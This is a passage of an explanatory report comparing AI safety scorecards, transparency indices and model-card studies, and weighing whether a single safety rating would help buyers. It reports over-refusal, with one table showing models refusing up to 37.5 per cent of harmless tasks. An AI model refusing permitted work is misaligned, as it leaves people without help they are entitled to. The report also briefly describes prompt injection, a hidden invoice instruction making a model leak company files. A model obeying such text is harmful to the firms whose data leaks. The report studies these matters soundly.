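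The April scorecard has seven rows on jailbreaks and misuse of tools, all scored so that lower is safer. Their simple average is 17.2 for Muse Spark and 18.2 for GPT-5.4, so Muse Spark looks slightly safer. That order depends on the cyber misuse row. Without it, the averages are 18.6 and 11.4, and GPT-5.4 looks much safer. Averaging such different tests is crude, but any overall ranking has to combine them somehow.

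That row comes from Meta's private set of hacking requests. Such a test can favour Meta's own model even if Meta runs it honestly, because Meta wrote the content policy that decides what a model should refuse and presumably trained Muse Spark to follow it. A rival model trained to follow different rules about security research would score lower for following them. Similarly, part of the gap on BioTIER may exist because OpenAI and Google decided to answer more questions from biologists.

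In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) updated the comparison with newer rivals, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and changed several rows. Scores for the same models also differed between the two reports. On StrongREJECT v2, a jailbreak test, the original Muse Spark scored 44.6 per cent in April but 25.2 per cent in July, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 81.7 to 51.0. Since both fell so far, a change in the test is more likely than an improvement in both models. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5 per cent, a large improvement on July's figure for its predecessor, but a reader who used April's figure would overstate the gain.

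By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer flagship models than the ones in the July table, so the table was of limited use to anyone choosing a current model.

### Studies of what developers disclose

Several groups have studied the quality of disclosure instead of comparing safety scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including six on risk assessment and ten on information sharing. In July, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover companies' governance and plans for advanced AI as well as their tests. They use evidence up to 3 June, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores "are not certifications"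 of how safely individual models perform.

One indicator in the previous edition, from winter 2025, is closer to what readers of system cards need. For one leading model from each of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute recorded which dangerous capabilities the developer had tested, how it ran the tests and whether it compared the results with human performance. The developers' disclosures differed widely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their cyber tests in some detail, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention any. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons, but did not disclose its methods.

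This indicator covers frontier models that developers have since replaced. It has no category for conventional attacks or propaganda, and it classifies xAI's persuasiveness test under the category of scheming and misalignment. It measures only disclosure, so a developer could do well by describing a weak test in great detail.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an annual study, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the researchers had updated their criteria for the first time. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The fall therefore reflects changes in the criteria and in the companies scored, as well as in the companies' behaviour.

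The 13 models include frontier systems of their time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, as well as IBM's models for businesses and an image generator from Midjourney. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that submitted their own may have had an advantage, because they could supply details that are hard for outsiders to find.

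The largest of these studies, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), mostly covers models that are not frontier models. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects, and found 64,116 such sections. About 85 per cent of these contained nothing substantial, usually because the uploader had not filled in the standard template. Only about 2 per cent of all the cards contained anything specific about risk.

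Rao and colleagues then used GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks, and checked samples by hand. Misuse made up 4 per cent of the risks developers mentioned, but 22 per cent of the harms in a database of AI incidents. The database relies largely on news reports, which may over-represent dramatic cases such as deepfake scams, so the true gap could be smaller.

Many of these models are small, and some could hardly help an attacker. A blank section does little harm on a model that recognises bird species, but it matters more on an altered copy of a powerful open-weight model, because the original developer's refusal scores no longer apply and whoever uploaded the copy may not have tested it.

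### Different readers need different comparisons

A business buyer needs results for the version it will use, with the tools it will connect. Meta tested how well Muse Spark 1.1 resists attacks on tool-using agents without any system-level defences, and advises customers to add their own, such as strict limits on which tools the model can use. Such a buyer would learn little from scores for Meta's own chatbot. Prompt injection may matter more to the buyer than bomb-making, since a hidden instruction in an invoice could make the model leak the company's files.

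Business customers may also have more power to demand answers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to businesses are considerably more transparent than the others, although it covered only four such companies.

Parents who want to know how a chatbot treats teenagers can find a section on this in OpenAI's card for Astra. The model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Extremism isn't one of the six, so a parent worried about recruitment has to rely on tests designed for users in general. The protections also depend on OpenAI knowing or correctly guessing that the user is under 18. The card compares Astra only with another OpenAI model, which doesn't help a parent choose between companies.

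A security team doesn't choose which model an attacker uses, so it needs to know what the most capable model available to attackers can do, and at what cost. A refusal score for the model its own company bought is nearly irrelevant to that question. The team may even want a less restrictive model to test its own defences.

### Would a simple rating help?

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people in three focus groups what a short summary of an AI system's risks should contain. One developer wanted a "star-based rating" to show buyers how safe a system is before they buy it. A member of the public wanted the card to show straight away how safe the product is and who certified it.

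The researchers designed a short card with a bar showing an AI system's risk level under the EU's AI Act. They asked 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, to write an email supporting or opposing a system, using either the card or a full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

The study is good evidence that people can use a short summary, but weaker evidence for giving chatbots risk ratings. Each system in the study had one defined use, such as a supermarket checkout that recognises customers, and its risk level came from legal categories. A chatbot has many uses, and somebody would have to calculate its rating from tests. A well-written email also doesn't prove that its writer judged the risk correctly.

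The best argument for a rating is that few customers will read 70 pages to find the assessment of dangerous capabilities, so without one most will choose a model by price, reputation or advertising. Even a rough rating could be a better guide than these, and developers might compete to improve their ratings.

The main argument against a single rating is that it has to combine things that conflict. In July, Meta tested four models on malicious tasks from AgentHarm and on harmless ones:

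| Model | Malicious tasks completed (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 21.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3.4 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.4 | 5.7 |

The order is exactly reversed between the two columns, so Claude would come top in a rating based on the first and bottom in one based on the second. Any combined score depends on how many refusals of harmless requests are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, and a hospital and a bank might reasonably disagree about that.

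A single rating would also go out of date whenever a developer updated a model or its safeguards, and developers would have a reason to train models to do well on the tests behind it. Separate ratings for particular uses, such as teenagers' accounts or agents that read outside files, would avoid most of the weighting problem. An independent tester would still need to run the same tests on the products customers actually get, and repeat them after each major update.

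A more basic limitation of misuse ratings is that if a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, the victims will mostly be people who never chose that chatbot. A food label, by contrast, works partly because the person who reads it usually eats the food. On these figures, a customer who switches from Claude Opus 4.8 to Gemini 3.1 Pro would get far fewer pointless refusals and suffer almost none of the harm from the extra help to criminals. Many customers might therefore prefer the model with the worse misuse rating.

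Even customers who cared about strangers' safety could do little to protect them by choosing a safer model. If nine in ten customers switched to the safest model, an attacker could still use the least safe one. A misuse rating would protect the public mainly if it led developers or regulators to fix the worst models.
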